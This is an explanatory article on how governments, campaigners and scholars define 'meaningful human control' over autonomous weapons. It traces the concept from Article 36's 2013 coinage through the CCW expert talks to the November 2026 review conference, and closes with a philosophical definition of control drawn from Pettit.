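# Defining "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons: what control is, what it is for, and how the definition affects policy

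## What does "meaningful human control" refer to, and why is its definition disputed?

"Meaningful human control" is a standard that campaigners, diplomats and scholars have proposed for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once a person has activated them. The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase in 2013, and it spread quickly through the international talks on such weapons. People who agree on little else in those talks use the phrase, but they disagree about what it means.

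The disagreement matters because the definition determines which weapons a rule requiring meaningful human control would allow. Under a loose reading, a commander who programs a drone and sends it off controls whatever it then attacks, while a strict reading requires a person to examine each target. States have discussed the issue for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Anews reported that in November 2026 the treaty's review conference in Geneva gave a group of government experts two more years to work on an instrument and left open whether it would be legally binding.

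### What counts as an autonomous weapon

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), whose mandate includes promoting the law of war, defines an autonomous weapon by how it comes to fire. A person activates the weapon, and its sensors then detect something in the surroundings, such as heat, movement, weight or a radar signal. If the reading fits the weapon's "target profile", a general description such as the shape or infrared signature of a type of military vehicle, the weapon applies force. This process does not require artificial intelligence, and some weapons that use it, such as mines, are crude. Other examples are the automatic guns that ships carry against incoming missiles and some "loitering munitions", drones that circle until they find something to hit.

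The definition excludes weapons that only navigate by themselves or lock on to a target that a person has already chosen. It also excludes decision-support tools, the software that helps people pick targets. The user of a weapon that meets the definition decides to attack without picking the particular target. As the ICRC (2026) has since explained, the user cannot determine in advance who or what the weapon will strike, or exactly when or where.

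The United States starts from a similar definition. The Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...". Some of these weapons are "operator-supervised", which means that an operator can step in and stop an engagement. "Semi-autonomous" weapons are a separate class because they are meant to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A target group is something like a particular formation of enemy tanks, not every tank of a given model. The Congressional Research Service observes that these categories depend mainly on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, not on how sophisticated the weapon is. A missile that guides itself to an aircraft chosen by the pilot who fired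 it is therefore semi-autonomous, even if its guidance system is advanced.

The two definitions differ on borderline cases such as mines, which the Department of Defense exempts from its directive and the ICRC regards as unsophisticated autonomous weapons. The American wording may also change. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. No update had appeared by the end of September, according to RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»*, a Russian-language account of Washington Post reporting.

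### In, on and off the loop

An older shorthand describes the human's position relative to a "loop", the repeated cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and firing. A human is in the loop if the weapon needs a person's approval for each attack. A human is on the loop if the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can intervene only to stop it. A human is off the loop (many writers say "out of the loop") if no one can intervene after launch.

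*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, an article on the law and security site Just Security, matches "in the loop" to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous class and "on the loop" to its operator-supervised class, but the match is only approximate. The Congressional Research Service equates the Pentagon's autonomous weapons with "human out of the loop", although that class includes weapons an operator can override. One writer can therefore classify a ship's gun as "on the loop" while another classifies the same gun as "out of the loop".

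The terms also describe how people use a weapon as much as what it can do. Anduril, an American arms maker, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, since the drone can carry out a whole mission by itself. Yet in a 2023 interview that Just Security cites, the company's chief executive said that the operator makes the final decision on whether to engage, which puts that person in the loop. A change of orders could take that decision away from the operator without any change to the drone. Official expectations are shifting in that direction. A Bloomberg story, NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, reports that a targeting doctrine from April 2026 describes a future shift from humans initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring".

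A person can be correctly described as "in the loop" yet know almost nothing about the target or have no time to think about it.

### The legal background

International humanitarian law, the law governing the conduct of war, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to any others. Three of its rules come up often in debates about these weapons. Distinction requires the parties to a conflict to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects is excessive relative to the expected military advantage. Precaution requires the parties to take feasible steps to protect civilians from the effects of their attacks.

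Autonomous weapons make these rules harder to apply because of timing. The ICRC holds that people must judge whether an attack is lawful, and that with an autonomous weapon they can do so only before activation, when they do not yet know what it will hit. This judgment is easier for an enemy warship, which will very likely still be a lawful target an hour later, than for a soldier, who may surrender or fall unconscious within seconds and so gain legal protection. The ICRC concludes that users must ensure in advance that every strike the weapon might make is lawful, across the whole area and time in which it is active.

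### Where the phrase came from

In March 2013 Lord Astor of Hever, a British defence minister, promised the House of Lords that the operation of weapons systems "will always be under human control". Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), published the next month, compared that promise with a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note. The note described a drone that looks for targets and reports them to a supervisor. It said that moving from there to a drone that fires based on its own sensor data would be "only a small technical step", and that this would be entirely legal if the controlling system properly assessed the legal principles.

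Article 36 argued that both statements could be true because "human control" had no fixed content. Nobody expects an autonomous weapon to operate without a person setting some parameters of its mission, so if setting parameters is enough, every such weapon is under human control and the minister's promise excludes none of them. The word "meaningful" was meant to require more than that. In a briefing for members of parliament, Article 36 (2015) explained that control also had to be more than a person pressing a button when a computer indicates they should.

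The 2013 paper lists three requirements. First, operators and planners need adequate information about the target area, why a particular object has been suggested as a target, the aims of the mission, and the weapon's likely immediate and longer-term effects. Second, a human operator must start the attack by a positive action. Third, those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for what happens. Article 36 did not present the list as complete. The list reflects its view that nobody can specify the point at which civilian harm becomes excessive, so applying the legal rule of proportionality requires a moral judgement, which software cannot "solve".

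The full demand was for meaningful human control "over individual attacks", so its meaning depends partly on what counts as one attack. Article 36 says that one attack may include several target objects, but that control stops being meaningful if a weapon goes on to make several attacks that each need their own timely consideration. Applying this test requires a way to count attacks. If a weapon strikes five times in an afternoon, some might count one attack and others would count five. The ICRC treats each engagement of a specific target as a separate attack that begins at activation, but acknowledges that views differ.

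Others soon took up the phrase, but often dropped its ending. IBTimes UK's *Rage Against The Machines* reported that Thomas Nash, Article 36's director, still called for control over "every individual attack" at the launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. But IBTimes UK's *UK Stance on Autonomous Killer Robots is 'Meaningless' says Campaign Group* reported that Christof Heyns, a United Nations special rapporteur, asked the Human Rights Council in 2013 that people retain "meaningful control over weapons of war". Control over a weapon differs from control over an attack, because an army may keep a missile battery under excellent control, with trained crews and a working off switch, and still know little about what it will hit in a particular attack.

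In 2014, the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) raised the question of what humans should control. A heading in its report *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* reads "Meaningful Human Control over ______?" Many states had already welcomed the idea of meaningful human control at a meeting of experts that May, though others thought it needed more development. UNIDIR found it "intuitively appealing even if the concept is not precisely defined".

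The phrase "meaningful human control" appealed to diplomats partly because governments could support it without first settling which machines it covered. To discuss "autonomy", they had to say where an automatic machine ends and an autonomous one begins, and guess what engineers will build in twenty years. UNIDIR pointed out that discussing human control avoids both problems. Officials with no technical training can follow the discussion, and it leaves room for ethics as well as law. It also starts from a goal most states might already share, keeping some form of control over all their weapons. Britain and the United States already had policies with similar wording: Britain's referred to "human control" and the United States' to "appropriate levels of human judgment".

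The term's looseness also let governments support it while meaning different things. UNIDIR recorded that, for some, control means that an operator monitors the system and makes every critical decision, especially the decision to attack a given target. Others think that good design and reliable, predictable functioning can provide enough control with nobody in the loop.

UNIDIR thought "meaningful human control" might work without a definition, since treaties on the conduct of war use terms such as "unnecessary suffering" without defining them. That seems right for a phrase meant to start a discussion, but UNIDIR itself accepted that a binding norm would need a shared understanding of how such control works in practice. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warned in Just Security that without a clear definition the phrase risked being "only a pleasant-sounding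 catchphrase", and that a vague term in an international agreement could produce bad policy. The British government came to a similar view before the formal talks of 2017. According to Article 36's *UK government*, it called working definitions of both autonomous weapons and "human control" an essential first step.

### Three questions in one phrase

Some of the quarrel over the definition is a real disagreement. Some of it comes from people answering different questions.

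Some disputes are about what relation a person must have to a weapon to control what it does. For example, people disagree about whether instructions given in advance can amount to control, or whether the person must be able to intervene when the weapon acts.

People also disagree about how much control a rule should require. Two lawyers may agree that a commander who sets where and how long a drone flies has some control over its attacks, but disagree about whether that control is enough. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security give the example of a fighter pilot who fires at an enemy beyond visual range. The pilot may have a few seconds to decide, knows the enemy only through sensors and computers, and relies on more computers to guide the missile. The researchers count this as meaningful human control, and argue in Just Security that a standard which excludes large numbers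 of weapons in uncontroversial use for decades must have failed to capture what is new about autonomy. UNIDIR cites the analyst Paul Scharre, who found that many existing weapons would in fact fail one set of minimum standards proposed at the 2014 meeting. Critics of those older weapons could reply that long use does not make a practice acceptable.

People also want control for different reasons. The same researchers found three concerns in what advocates had written: that no one would be accountable for a machine's attacks, that soldiers would offload moral responsibility for killing, and that weapons would run out of control on the battlefield. A very reliable machine might satisfy someone worried about weapons running out of control, but it would not satisfy someone worried about soldiers offloading moral responsibility.

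Article 36's three requirements combine what control is, how much is needed and why it is wanted. Positive action by an operator is part of what control is. "Adequate" information sets an amount. Accountability looks more like a reason for wanting control, or a hoped-for result. Suppose an officer studies a target with care, understands the weapon perfectly and fires, and a law then shields the officer from any prosecution or discipline. By Article 36's list, meaningful human control was missing. Most people would say that the officer controlled the attack completely and that the fault lay in the law.

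### Defining a thing by its make-up or by its effects

Definitions of control also differ in whether they describe a mechanism or the power it gives someone. For example, a mechanic might define a car's brake by its parts and how they work, as pads that press on a disc when the driver pushes a pedal. A road-safety official might define it as whatever gives the driver the power to stop the car. Usually both definitions fit the same object. But if the pads have worn away, the mechanic would say the car has a bad brake, while the official would say it has no brake.

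An analytical definition of control states what control consists of, without mentioning the good it should do. An effect-based account defines control, or justifies the demand for it, by results such as lawful attacks, accountability or respect for human life.

The choice of definition affects what anyone can discover. If "brake" means pads and a disc, a track test can show how well brakes stop cars, but if it means whatever stops the car, brakes stop cars by definition. Similarly, a person who defines human control as the kind that keeps attacks lawful cannot then ask whether human control keeps attacks lawful. But defining a brake by its parts has a drawback for a legislator. A law requiring only that every car have a brake would allow a car with useless pads, unless it also set a stopping distance. Defining a brake as whatever stops the car already includes a performance standard.

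Most proposals for defining meaningful human control mix a description of control itself with the effects it should have. The Center for a New American Security's researchers begin from effects. They list the three concerns and conclude in Just Security that any definition "ought to address these issues". The components they then propose sound more like a description of control itself: operators make informed, conscious decisions to use a weapon; they know enough about the target, weapon and context to ensure that the action is lawful; and design, testing and training ensure "effective control" over the weapon's use. But the second component returns to lawfulness, which is an effect, and the third uses the word "control", which it should help to explain.

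### Four cases

Arguments about control are hard to judge in the abstract, and four cases make them easier to test.

The oldest technology is a sea mine. A navy lays it in a strait and leaves. The mine may stay there for months until a passing hull produces the signal its sensor is set to detect, and then it explodes. In this example, nobody can switch it off from a distance. States have long tried to limit how long such weapons stay active. UNIDIR notes that a 1907 Hague convention sets such a limit for unanchored sea mines.

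A warship's anti-missile gun, such as the American Phalanx, works within seconds. An officer turns on its automatic mode when an attack threatens. When radar detects an incoming missile, the gun tracks it and fires without waiting for approval, while an operator watches and can stop it. The US Department of Defense exempts supervised systems that defend crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks from its special senior review, provided that they target objects and not people.

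In the third case, a commander sends out a drone to search an area for one hour and attack any vehicle of a set type it finds there. The commander chooses the area, time and vehicle type, but not the individual vehicles, and does not know whether there are any. The drone has no radio link, so nobody can call it back. The Israeli Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, similarly searches for and attacks enemy radars. According to Just Security, Ukrainian intelligence has described a more recent Russian drone, the V2U, as able to find and attack targets with no operator involved.

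In the last case, an officer sits at a screen while software sorts through sensor data and proposes targets one after another. The officer must approve each target before anything happens to it, and has a few seconds to decide.

| Case | Place of the human | ICRC definition | US directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea mine | Off the loop | Autonomous weapon | Does not apply |
| Ship's anti-missile gun | On the loop | Autonomous weapon | Autonomous, operator-supervised |
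| Searching drone | Off the loop | Autonomous weapon | Autonomous |
| Officer approving targets | In the loop | Outside the definition | Semi-autonomous |

The drone counts as autonomous in the American scheme because its commander has named only a type of vehicle, which is not a "specific target group". The classification of the officer's case may change. The Center for Strategic and International Studies argues in *Defining Autonomy* that software that fuses sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system, regardless of what delivers the explosive.

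## How do governments and campaigners define the control they call for?

Governments and campaigners use several formulas for the control they want over autonomous weapons. The formulas differ on who must exercise control, over what, when, and with how much knowledge. Those details determine what each formula would mean for the commander who sends out a drone to search an area for an hour.

### Control over each attack

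*Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, 2016) gave delegates to the Geneva talks a detailed version of the campaigners' formula. Moyes was managing partner of Article 36, which had introduced the phrase three years earlier. The paper treats technology as a tool for turning a user's intent into an outcome in a particular setting. A user in control therefore needs accurate information about the outcome sought, how the technology works and the setting. The technology must be predictable, reliable and transparent. A person must start it while the information is current, and there must be a means of timely intervention. Someone must also be accountable "to a certain standard".

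Roff and Moyes attach little importance to the word "meaningful". They often leave it out, and think it mainly signals that governments still have to work out what form of control they require. Among other things, they ask for "sufficient" predictability and "sufficient" confidence in the information. They admit that these levels are hard to specify, and consider setting them a political choice.

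Roff and Moyes require timely intervention, but they allow it to come from another system or process as well as from a human, because some systems work faster than people can. "Timely" can mean anything from picoseconds to days. A ship's anti-missile gun might therefore meet the requirement with an automatic cut-out and nobody at the console.

The formula is much stricter about attacks. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, places duties of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Roff and Moyes infer that people must apply legal judgment to each attack, and that someone at the tactical level must do this because that is the lowest level at which the law calls for it. On their reading, a general's approval of a whole campaign is not enough, and a weapon may not move from one attack to the next unless a human orders it to.

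Roff and Moyes argue that governments need a further rule even if they already obey the law on attacks, because that law does not specify how far an "attack" may extend in space or time. Article 36's original formula had the same problem. If armies begin to treat a day of strikes across a province as a single attack, each legal judgment covers more ground and rests on less information, without any change in the rules. They want the control requirement to prevent this gradual expansion.

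But their requirement also depends on what counts as one attack, which is unclear. An hour's search of a small valley could plausibly be one attack, but an hour's search of a whole region is harder to describe that way. Roff and Moyes give a good reason to define an attack narrowly, since a commander can predict less as the area and time grow, but they give no measure of how large or long one attack can be.

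### The American formula

The central requirement of the US Department of Defense's directive is that designers build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This covers much the same people as Roff and Moyes's formula, but most of the other terms differ. The requirement uses "judgment" instead of "control", and a person can form a judgment without having any control over the machine once it is running. "The use of force" is broader than an individual attack, and "appropriate" sets no minimum level of judgment.

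The directive also requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a time and area that fit the commander's intentions, and otherwise to break off or ask for further instructions. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The Congressional Research Service explains that the required judgment means human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control of it.

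American officials have defended this choice of words. In the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?* (2025), Masoud Zamani, a lecturer in international law, quotes their objection that a focus on control "would obscure rather than clarify the genuine challenges in this ...". They argue that no fixed level of human judgment suits every context, and that a computer may perform some functions better than a person. Zamani also worries about weapons that depend on remote control, citing Russia's Uran-9 combat robot, which Russia tried out in Syria and whose operators often lost the ability to steer it.

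This objection is strong against any rule requiring a person to steer or watch every weapon, but weaker against Roff and Moyes, who mostly ask for knowledge, a current decision and a fresh order for each attack. It also leaves open who should decide what is appropriate. Under the directive, the department that wants to use the weapon decides.

### Limits on targets

The ICRC frames control in terms of the weapon's effects. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it urged states to keep a proposed ban on using autonomous weapons if the user cannot anticipate their effects before activation and limit them as the law requires.

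The ICRC would then restrict the targets. It wants to ban weapons that a person's presence can trigger, or whose target profile represents people, and to limit other autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, missiles, military radars and warships. Armies may lawfully attack other things because of how the enemy is using them at the time. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while, then returns to carrying civilians before the weapon strikes. A tank does not change in this way, so a commander can judge it in advance with much less risk of error. Under these rules, the drone could spend its hour searching for tanks but not lorries.

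Human Rights Watch, a member of the Stop Killer Robots campaign, put more emphasis on the people giving the orders. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) records the statement that Bonnie Docherty delivered in Geneva on 1 September. She asked states to keep several components of control that were then in the draft text:

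- a responsible chain of command, so that a human can assess whether the weapon's use meets legal obligations and ethical considerations
- limits on scale, type of target, time, space and number of engagements
- assurance that only a human can change the weapon's target and mission parameters
- the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon

None of these requires anyone to approve an individual target, so a drone could in principle search for a long time and still satisfy them all. Human Rights Watch supported the draft as a basis for treaty negotiations and wanted to add a ban on targeting people later. According to Anews, Stop Killer Robots also wants to prohibit weapons that humans cannot meaningfully control and to regulate the rest.

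### What the definitions have in common

Jonathan Kwik's *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2022) builds one framework from five elements that recur across the many proposed definitions. "Awareness" means knowing the weapon and the situation on the ground. "Weaponeering" means choosing a suitable weapon for the particular attack. "Context control" means setting the conditions in which the weapon operates, for example where and for how long. The other two elements are predictability and accountability.

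Kwik orders these elements so that each depends on those before it. Awareness informs the choice of weapon and the limits on its use. Awareness and those limits allow the commander to predict what will happen, and all of this makes it possible to hold the commander accountable. If awareness fails, the later steps fail too. Kwik writes that awareness can fail when the controller is poorly trained, knows too little about the surroundings, or shows automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without adequate checking.

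Accountability is as hard to place in these lists as it was in Article 36's. Roff and Moyes count it as an element of control, while Kwik treats it as the result of the other elements. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that accountability is possible only with meaningful human control.

Zamani sets out the elements of human control that states named when the UN Secretary-General collected their views in 2024. People should have sufficient information about the weapon and the setting, and be able to exercise the judgment that humanitarian law requires. They should also be able to limit the weapon's tasks, targets, duration, area and scale, change its mission, and interrupt or deactivate it.

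These lists overlap considerably on knowledge and advance limits, but less on powers after launch, such as changing the mission or calling the weapon back. Zamani points out that a munition cannot return once someone has activated it, although responsibility for it is relatively easy to trace because a human decided to activate it. Planning software that replaces staff officers raises the opposite problem, because a human decision may be far removed from the eventual strike. He asks whether the requirement of control forbids such software or only obliges its users to fit an off switch.

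### Control over a weapon's whole life

Many of these elements depend on work done long before an attack. A commander can predict a weapon's behaviour only if engineers have designed it to be predictable, testers have found out where it fails, and crews have stored and maintained it properly. The ICRC regards testing in realistic and variable conditions as essential to making human control meaningful. The commander also needs guidance about the conditions the weapon suits, because a weapon that behaves predictably over open sea may not do so over a town. Roff and Moyes therefore argue for three layers of control: before hostilities, during attacks, and afterwards, when investigators and courts hold people to account. The last layer affects the earlier ones, since people who expect to answer for their actions have a reason to take care.

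Roff and Moyes think control in design supports control over attacks but cannot replace it. Zamani starts from similar premises but thinks meaningful human control works better as a framework for reviewing weapons and building in safeguards before deployment than as a standard for combat. He doubts that such a standard would work in real conditions.

Zamani's version requires much less of the commander when the weapon is used. Its weakness is that a designer or legal reviewer cannot know which vehicles will be in a certain valley on a certain afternoon. Through early control, they can tell the commander what the weapon tends to do, but information about the place has to come from someone who has looked at it recently.

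### From "meaningful" to "context-appropriate"

Both versions of the argument influenced the talks in Geneva. A group of governmental experts, known as the GGE on LAWS ("lethal autonomous weapons systems"), worked from 2024 to 2026 on elements for a possible agreement. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, wrote a "rolling text" that he revised as governments commented on it. The text used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" instead of "meaningful human control".

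The new phrase combines the campaigners' word "control" with two terms from American policy, "appropriate" and "judgment". "Context-appropriate" allows the amount of control to vary, whereas "meaningful" suggests a standard that control must reach everywhere. During the 2025 talks the chair asked states how far this went, including whether the phrase meant that in some situations people could exercise control indirectly, for instance before the weapon selects its target. His question is recorded in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* from Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks. By September 2026 the change of wording had become a subject of its own, and UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a side event whose title includes "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'".

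The legal force of the phrase changed as well. A November 2024 version would have prohibited the use of autonomous weapons that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgment, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* explains that a later revision moved the phrase from a section on existing law to one on obligations specific to autonomous weapons. The move may not have strengthened the phrase, because the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, no longer contained the prohibition.

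In the December text, context-appropriate judgment and control is "needed to ensure" that the use and effects of the weapons comply with international law. States "should ensure" it through a list of measures, which the text does not present as complete:

- a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations
- effects that those responsible for the weapon's use can adequately anticipate and control, with limits on types of target, duration, area and number of engagements
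- no significant change to the mission by the system itself without human intervention
- timely deactivation "and/or" a mechanism that makes the weapon destroy or disable itself
- a defined perimeter, and use only against military objects

The same text calls for judgment and control across the weapon's life cycle, training and realistic testing, and measures against automation bias. Its firm language appears elsewhere, for example in the rule that "it is prohibited" to use a weapon whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires.

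The searching drone nearly meets the whole list. Its commander has set the area, the hour and the vehicle type, but would still have to cap the number of strikes and make sure that the vehicles were military. The drone has no radio link, but the "and/or" in the text would allow a self-destruct mechanism instead of an order to stop. The text sets no maximum for the time, area or number of strikes, so a much longer and wider search could also qualify if the commander could still anticipate its effects.

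| Formula | Who | Control over what | When | With what knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roff and Moyes | A commander at the tactical level | Each attack | Before each attack, with a means of intervening | The aim, the weapon and the setting |
| US directive | Commanders and operators | The use of force | Not fixed | Enough for "appropriate" judgment |
| ICRC | The user | Effects and kinds of target | Before activation | What effects the weapon will have |
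| Human Rights Watch | A responsible chain of command | Targets, time, space and number of engagements | Before launch, with power to deactivate | Enough to assess law and ethics |
| December 2025 text | Those responsible for the weapon's use | Use and effects | Across the life cycle | Effects "adequately anticipated" |

### The report of September 2026

The experts adopted their final report by consensus at a session dated Friday 4 September 2026, which ended early on Saturday after the chair proposed to "stop the clock" on Friday evening. The text is not binding, as Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reported.

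The chair described the report's contents a few days later, in a speech transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The report characterises the weapons and affirms that humanitarian law applies to them. It requires control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the international law that applies in armed conflict, and specifies how people exercise that control and judgment. It also covers responsibility, accountability and ways to reduce risk throughout the weapon's life.

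The wording about control changed again in the final week, to "control and human judgment". In this order, "human" clearly describes only the judgment, so a government could argue that software may supply the control. Human Rights Watch had strongly recommended that the text link "human" to both nouns, and Greece told the United Nations meeting that it preferred the initial wording. Some governments interpret the new wording more generously. France told the United Nations preparatory meeting that the report reaffirms that humans exercise control over autonomous systems. Italy described judgment and control that people exercise "directly or indirectly", which suggests that the answer to the chair's 2025 question was yes.

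Türkiye interpreted the same words narrowly. According to a United Nations transcript, it said before the adoption that references to control and human judgment create no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law and do not require constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use.

The requirement about knowledge also became weaker. The December text asked states to ensure that a weapon's capabilities, limits and likely effects "are understood". According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair told delegates on 3 September that understanding is difficult to ensure and that he had changed the draft so that these things *can* be understood. He described the adopted report in the same way. An army that issued clear manuals its officers had not read would fail the December wording but could satisfy this part of the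 later one.

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists further losses from the final version, which no longer refers to design and development, ethical considerations, or predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It also refers only to humanitarian law, whereas earlier drafts covered international law in general. These cuts removed much of what the whole-life argument had contributed. Human Rights Watch attributes the weakening to certain states, including Russia and the United States, and Reuters reported that the United States had sought flexibility on human judgment. The ICRC had asked states in August to keep the detailed measures on control, but Panama complained afterwards that some of the practical guidance on applying judgment and control was missing.

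The report's description of the weapons themselves is firmer. In his United Nations statement before the adoption, the chair explained that whether a system fits the description depends on what it can do, whatever its designers intended. His explanation of the phrase "specific group of targets" follows the American distinction between a particular formation and a whole class of targets, so the searching drone fits the description.

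### The review conference of November 2026

The experts' report then went to the convention's review conference, which had to decide what to do with it. Most governments had already stated their positions at the preparatory meeting in September.

Russia told that United Nations meeting that existing law fully covers these weapons and that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. It called human control an important part of complying with the law, but wanted each state to choose its own forms and methods. The United States praised the report's paragraphs on control and human judgment, and asked for a mandate of several years to clarify how existing law applies. It also proposed that states voluntarily share information about their practice. Türkiye opposed using the group's work as the basis for a binding treaty, and India wanted more time for deliberation and no "stigmatization" of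 new technology.

Supporters of a treaty wanted to start negotiating at once. Austria told the United Nations meeting that another mandate only for discussion would not resolve the outstanding issues, and South Africa also asked for a clear mandate to negotiate. Switzerland wanted a legally binding instrument but was willing to combine it with political commitments. The ICRC had called for negotiations in 2027. Amnesty International, Stop Killer Robots and Human Rights Watch asked for a one-year mandate (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026).

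Support had grown quickly. In September 2025, 42 states had said they were ready to move towards negotiations based on the rolling text, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. A year later Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations. Seventy of them were parties to the convention, a majority of its 128 members. By the time of the conference, about 100 countries supported binding rules, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which summarised a Reuters report. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had formally proposed negotiations.

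This convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision even if a majority supports it. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The conference opened on 16 November and ended early on Saturday 21 November with a compromise. Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate" in the mandate, and Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the participants agreed on "develop" instead.

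Within their two-year mandate, the experts will also recommend the instrument's legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol to the convention. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that the path to a binding instrument was "still open", Anews reported. The ICRC regretted the lack of an immediate mandate to negotiate. It pointed to a resolution that a UN General Assembly committee approved in October, in which 163 states called for negotiations. Those states still need the agreement of the governments that opposed binding rules, so any common definition of control must be acceptable to Russia and the United States.

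## What is the least that counts as control?

Governments and campaigners add conditions to the word "control", such as a recent decision, a time limit or a way to deactivate the weapon. A minimal definition leaves these out and states only what any case of control must have, whether a person is controlling a missile, a car or the temperature of a room.

A minimal definition of control can be built from the philosopher Philip Pettit's work on democracy. Democracy means control by the people, so a theory of democracy has to explain how millions of people could control a state. Pettit's "Three Conceptions of Democratic Control" (2008) compares three answers. The people might merely have a causal influence on government, they might direct it intentionally with a single collective will, or their influence might give it a direction without any collective will. Using Pettit's answer for weapons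 means applying it outside its original subject.

### Influence without direction

Suppose a faulty thermostat switches the heating on and off at random. It has a large influence on the room's temperature, but nobody would say that it controls it. A working thermostat may change the temperature less, but it does control it, because its changes tend to bring the room towards the temperature set on the dial.

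Pettit makes the same point with traffic in a later book. As Ingham (2015) retells the example in *Theorems and Models in Political Theory*, a man who stands in the middle of a junction waving his hands causes chaos, while a police officer who does the same gets the cars to move in a pattern. Both influence the traffic, but only the officer controls it. A summary of Pettit's view published by IEET, a technology ethics institute, attributes the difference to the drivers, who see meaning and authority in the officer's signals but not in the other man's. Whether someone has control can therefore depend on how other people or machines respond, not only on what that person does.

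### Direction without a single will

The working thermostat controls the temperature without having any intentions. A definition of control as influence plus intention, where the controller forms a plan and makes events follow it, is therefore too demanding in general, though it describes the police officer well.

Groups of people also make it hard to say what counts as control. Suppose three flatmates share a heating dial. Each turns it up when cold and down when hot, and they never discuss it. The room settles at around 20 degrees, which none of them chose but all can live with. If one of them started to feel the cold more, the room would get a little warmer. Together they control the temperature, although they never made a joint decision about it.

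Pettit thinks a people can control a state in roughly this way. *The Control Theory of Legitimacy* (Pettit 2019) argues that citizens of a legitimate state need an equal share in imposing a discipline on what it does, but need not have "collective command" over it.

### The formula

Putting influence and direction together gives a definition:

> A controls X when A has influence over X and that influence pushes X in a direction that fits A.

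The wording comes from Pettit (2012), who writes in *Democratic control* that people control the state insofar as they have an influence that "pushes it in a direction that they find acceptable". He adds that this influence must be "individualized", which he thinks requires that individuals can contest decisions; "unconditioned", which depends on citizens who are prepared to resist; and "efficacious", so that private lobbies and electoral pressures do not distort it. These requirements describe the control that a free people should have over its government. Someone who controls a heating dial needs none of them, so the minimal definition drops them.

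*A* is the person, group or device that has control. For *human* control, *A* must be one or more people.

*X* is best understood as something that can turn out in different ways, such as where a car goes or whether a building gets hit. Control over a weapon therefore has a different *X* from control over an attack. Wood (2026) says that if he fired a gun blindly into the air, he would control the weapon but not exactly where the bullets land.

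*Influence* means that if A had acted differently, X would have turned out differently, or would at least have been more likely to.

The word *pushes* connects the two halves of the definition. A's influence has to be the reason the result fits what A wants. A child who turns a toy steering wheel in the back of a car doesn't control the car, even if it goes exactly where he wants, because the toy wheel has no effect on where the car goes.

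*Fits A* means that the result suits the aims A actually has, rather than those A ought to have, or suits A's dispositions if A has no aims. Ingham reports that Pettit makes this explicit for democracy, defining an "acceptable" direction as one that people are in fact disposed to accept. Ingham considers this a virtue, since control over something should make it sensitive to a person's real attitudes.

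The last term, fit, refers to results, but the result only has to suit A. The definition therefore still avoids mentioning the good that control does, as an analytical definition should. For example, a burglar controls his crowbar, and the burglary suits him even though it is wrong.

The formula therefore leaves open whether the control is good. Nyholm (2022), in *A new control problem?*, points out that people usually admire self-control and object to one person's control over another. Both count as control under the formula.

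The formula also leaves open whether there is enough control. *What does "Meaningful Human Control" mean?*, a discussion card made with Dstl, the British defence ministry's science laboratory, describes an unmarked dial that lets the user steer left or right but not choose how far. The card describes this as "bare control" that would probably not count as meaningful, but it is still control under the formula.

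Responsibility is also separate from control. The same card discusses a well-trained police dog that acts out of character because its surroundings have changed. The handler has done nothing wrong if nobody could have expected the change, but may be fully to blame if it was entirely predictable. In both cases, the handler loses control of the dog at the same moment and to the same extent.

### Two rival definitions and a dog on a lead

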